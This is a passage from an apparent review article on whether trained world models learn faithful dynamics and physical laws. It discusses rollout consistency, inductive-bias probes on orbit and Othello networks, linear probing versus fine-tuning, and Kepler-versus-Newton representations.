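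The same separation appeared in a released version of TD-MPC2 with 317 million parameters, trained on the true states of 30 control tasks. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and rollout consistency at 30 steps was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. On most of the walking tasks, the model earned nearly the maximum reward even though its rollout consistency was close to zero. However, some tasks are much harder to predict than others, so a correlation across tasks does not rule out that more accurate dynamics would help on any one of them.

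Random actions may also take a network into states it never encounters under its own control, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the tests on episodes produced by each model's own controller. In nearly every case rollout consistency was the same or lower. The exception was LeWorldModel trained on images of Reacher, where consistency collapsed within a few steps under random actions but levelled off near 70% on the model's own episodes. All the main tasks are simple and deterministic. The researchers present their results as counterexamples rather than as a claim about every world model.

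Besides faithfulness, planning with LeWorldModel requires distances between representations to rank outcomes correctly, because the planner compares plans by their distance from the goal's representation. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* derives a condition for this. Let c be a plan's true final distance from the goal, ε the largest rollout error, and μ and L the smallest and largest factors by which the encoder stretches distances. The planner's distance then lies between μc − ε and Lc + ε. If L is twice μ, the planner may choose a plan that ends 1.9 cm from the goal over one that ends 1 cm away, even with perfect prediction (ε = 0).

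On Push-T, the rank correlation between LeWorldModel's distances and the true distances was only 0.28 over random plans. Training the network to predict the action between two frames raised the correlation to 0.42 and success from 49% to 64%. Adding a target for the action that leads towards a goal raised success to 93% without raising the correlation further, so the ranking of random plans explains only part of the improvement.

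### Orbits and the inductive-bias probe

Planetary orbits pose a different problem, because more than one theory predicts them. Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a force,

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's theory also explains motions that Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

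Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which kind of knowledge a network acquires. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems, with each coordinate assigned to one of 7,000 bins. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of that from assuming the planet had not moved.

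Their test is called an inductive-bias probe, but it differs from the probes discussed so far because it retrains the whole network. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when data are scarce. If a network has learned Newton's mechanics, they argue, it should generalise from a few examples as though outputs depend on the Newtonian state, which consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. The test works as follows:

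1. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples, each labelled with a different simple function of the true state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
3. Take pairs of new inputs and measure how well the copies' predictions for one input predict their outputs for the other.
4. Compare the results with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state.

For inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, the quantity in step 3 is

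I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(xᵢ)), m_D(xⱼ))]

where m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, ℓ is a loss and h is a function from an allowed set. In the orbit test h leaves its input unchanged and ℓ is squared error, so I is high when the copies give the two inputs similar outputs. A network with the right bias should do this for the same pairs as the oracle.

Copies of the orbit network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. The result was nearly the same for a network trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses.

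Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict force. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of the solar system's eight planets, and the network's predictions elsewhere were poor. A nearest-neighbour method given the true state did well with the same sampling procedure.

In a larger test, they used 10,000 simulated systems. They took the predicted size of the force and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The nearest-neighbour method gave the correct law every time. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls this work the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation.

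The five formulas are weaker evidence than the poor predictions they were fitted to. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so they all come from the same function. The formulas may differ only because symbolic regression is unstable when no formula fits well.

The larger test also has features that make Newton's law hard to learn. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so the network cannot infer it from positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. But the planets' masses vary by a factor of 10,000, and a squared error on the raw forces gives light, distant planets almost no weight. The network's failure on the solar-system test is harder to attribute to these problems, because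 rescaling the forces separately for each planet avoided both of them.

### What the test measures in Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello, where the true state is the board. They measured how consistently the fine-tuned copies gave the same output for games that reach the same board, and different outputs for games that reach different boards, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). The trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. Copies that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, respectively.

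On these scores, training had not given the transformer a bias towards the board. Yet in Othello-GPT, a probe could read the board, and editing the network's representation of it changed the predicted moves to match. So the inductive-bias probe must measure something other than whether a network represents and uses a state. A network that keeps the history of moves alongside an accurate board could fail this test, because its fine-tuned copies can base their outputs on the history.

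The trained transformer was also much better at learning useful functions of the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to tell which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same architecture trained from random weights. They emphasise that, across architectures, better scores on the probe went with better transfer. But for the transformer, training greatly improved transfer without improving either of its probe scores.

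The networks seem instead to group boards by their legal next moves. Copies were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same next moves. When researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got some squares wrong but still gave a board with the right legal moves. Training a network to predict moves mainly rewards it for distinguishing boards that allow different moves.

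### Whether adaptation distorts the evidence

Fine-tuning changes the network that it is supposed to test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that it destroyed knowledge that the orbit network already had. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a single linear probe on the frozen activations of the tenth block. The table gives the results for force on 50 test sets outside the training distribution:

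| Method | Correlation with true force | Mean error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| MLP probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions correlated at about −0.9 with the true force, as though the sun repelled the planet. Fine-tuning changed the deep layers most. Among the neurons it altered most, the best correlations with speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while those with mass hardly changed. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow data, in which every orbit was around the same star.

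This explanation fits the solar-system test but not the larger one, where Vafa and colleagues used star masses from half to five times the sun's and still did not recover Newton's law. The comparison in the table also changes both the method and the training data. The linear probe learned from 10,000 examples drawn from the same range of systems as the original training data, while the fine-tuned network learned from the narrow set. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the data, researchers would have to give both methods the same labels.

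Internò and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect linear readability. For a physical quantity whose change over one step is Δs, they bound the error of the best linear probe W:

E‖Wh − Δs‖² ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

Here ε is the network's prediction error, Var(x) is the spread of the states, Δt is the time step and K measures how sharply the quantity curves as the state changes. Training reduces the first term but not the second, and gravity curves sharply near the sun, so an accurate network could satisfy the bound without making force readable. The derivation also assumes that the network adds a nearly linear function of its activations to the current state, whereas the orbit network chooses among bins.

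Their experiments on simulated fluids give the idea mixed support. They probed four kinds of network for total internal energy. On a supernova, which all the networks predicted badly, the linear probe failed, with a mean error of 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the error to 18%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can create an ability that was not available to a linear probe on the frozen network. Fine-tuning can also damage an ability that was already available.

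But networks with low prediction error did not always have readable states. On a simulated red supergiant star, two networks with prediction errors of 0.04 and 0.05 had probe errors above 90%. A third had a higher prediction error, 0.09, but a probe error of only 25.6%, so readability depended on architecture as well as accuracy.

Some of the recovered laws are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the turbulence simulation, symbolic regression on the probe's output gave an energy of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the correct 1.5. But pressure was one of the network's inputs, so the probe only had to read out a scaled copy of it. For orbits, the best formula was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, and in a simpler candidate the force grew with distance. The force can be partly decoded from the frozen network, but these formulas do not show that the network contains Newton's law.

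### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original orbit network failed and ask which design choices caused the failure. They first examine the 7,000 bins, each of which starts with an unrelated random vector, so the network has to learn that neighbouring bins are close in space. In the released network, a linear probe recovered each bin's coordinate from its vector with an R² of only about 0.86. In smaller experiments, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality of map.

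Liu and colleagues measured only the input vectors, so they go too far when they argue that the network lacks a good map and therefore cannot calculate distances, and so cannot calculate gravity. Each bin has a distinct vector, so no position is lost, and later layers may build a better map, as the network's accurate predictions suggest.

To fix this, they used continuous coordinates instead of bins. At first, small errors accumulated over long forecasts until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size.

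Even then, the network did not represent force precisely. The decisive choice was how many past positions it received:

| Past positions | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the network with two positions Newtonian and the one with 100 Keplerian. Intermediate lengths gave intermediate results. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, which they attribute to its greater resistance to noise. Anyone choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have picked the one that represented force less precisely.

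The algebra of motion makes the Newtonian result less surprising. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t+Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) − GMΔt² r(t) / ‖r(t)‖³

where M is the sun's mass. The first two terms are a weighted sum of the network's two inputs. The last is the acceleration due to gravity, multiplied by Δt². A network that predicts well from two positions has little choice but to compute something close to the force. With 100 positions it has other options, including fitting an ellipse.

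The labels "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" also describe what is easy to read, not what information is present. GM is always 1 in these simulations, so two exact positions a known time apart are normally enough to determine the orbit, and the orbit and a position together determine the force. The probes do not show that either network uses the quantity it is named after.

### Disagreements about facts and about laws

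The papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues did not try to read force from the frozen network, so the correlation of 0.91 does not contradict any of their measurements. Squaring that correlation shows that force explains at most 83% of the variance in the probe's readings, close to the R² of about 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found with long contexts. Internò and colleagues themselves say that the ordinary network encodes physics only approximately. The evidence from both groups suggests that force can be read only partly and imprecisely from a transformer with a long context.

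It is still unclear why fine-tuning fails. Vafa and colleagues infer that what the network learned was never organised around the Newtonian state, while Internò and colleagues infer that it was and that fine-tuning erased the evidence. Fine-tuning the network on varied stars with rescaled forces, and fitting a linear probe to the same labels, would help decide between these explanations.

The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as having learned a law. Vafa and colleagues hold that a network has learned Newton's mechanics only if it applies them when it learns something new from little data. Internò and colleagues look for the law's quantities in the frozen network's activations. Liu and colleagues require a local mechanism that produces the motion, and call accurate prediction "necessary but not sufficient". A network can meet any one of these standards and fail another, as the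 Othello transformer shows.

Faithfulness is a different standard, but meeting it would not settle the argument. A network could represent each orbit as an ellipse with a period and move the planet along it at the right rate. Such a network could satisfy both of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's conditions without representing force, because those conditions concern only the states and transitions of the modelled world.

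Kepler's and Newton's accounts give different predictions when that world changes. If the star suddenly lost half its mass, a network that had learned how force depends on mass and distance could predict the new path as soon as it had inferred the new mass. A network that fitted one ellipse to the last 100 positions would predict the wrong path until most of those positions came from the new orbit. Liu and colleagues expect a difference of this kind but did not test for it. None of the three orbit studies edited the represented force to check whether the predicted path would change.
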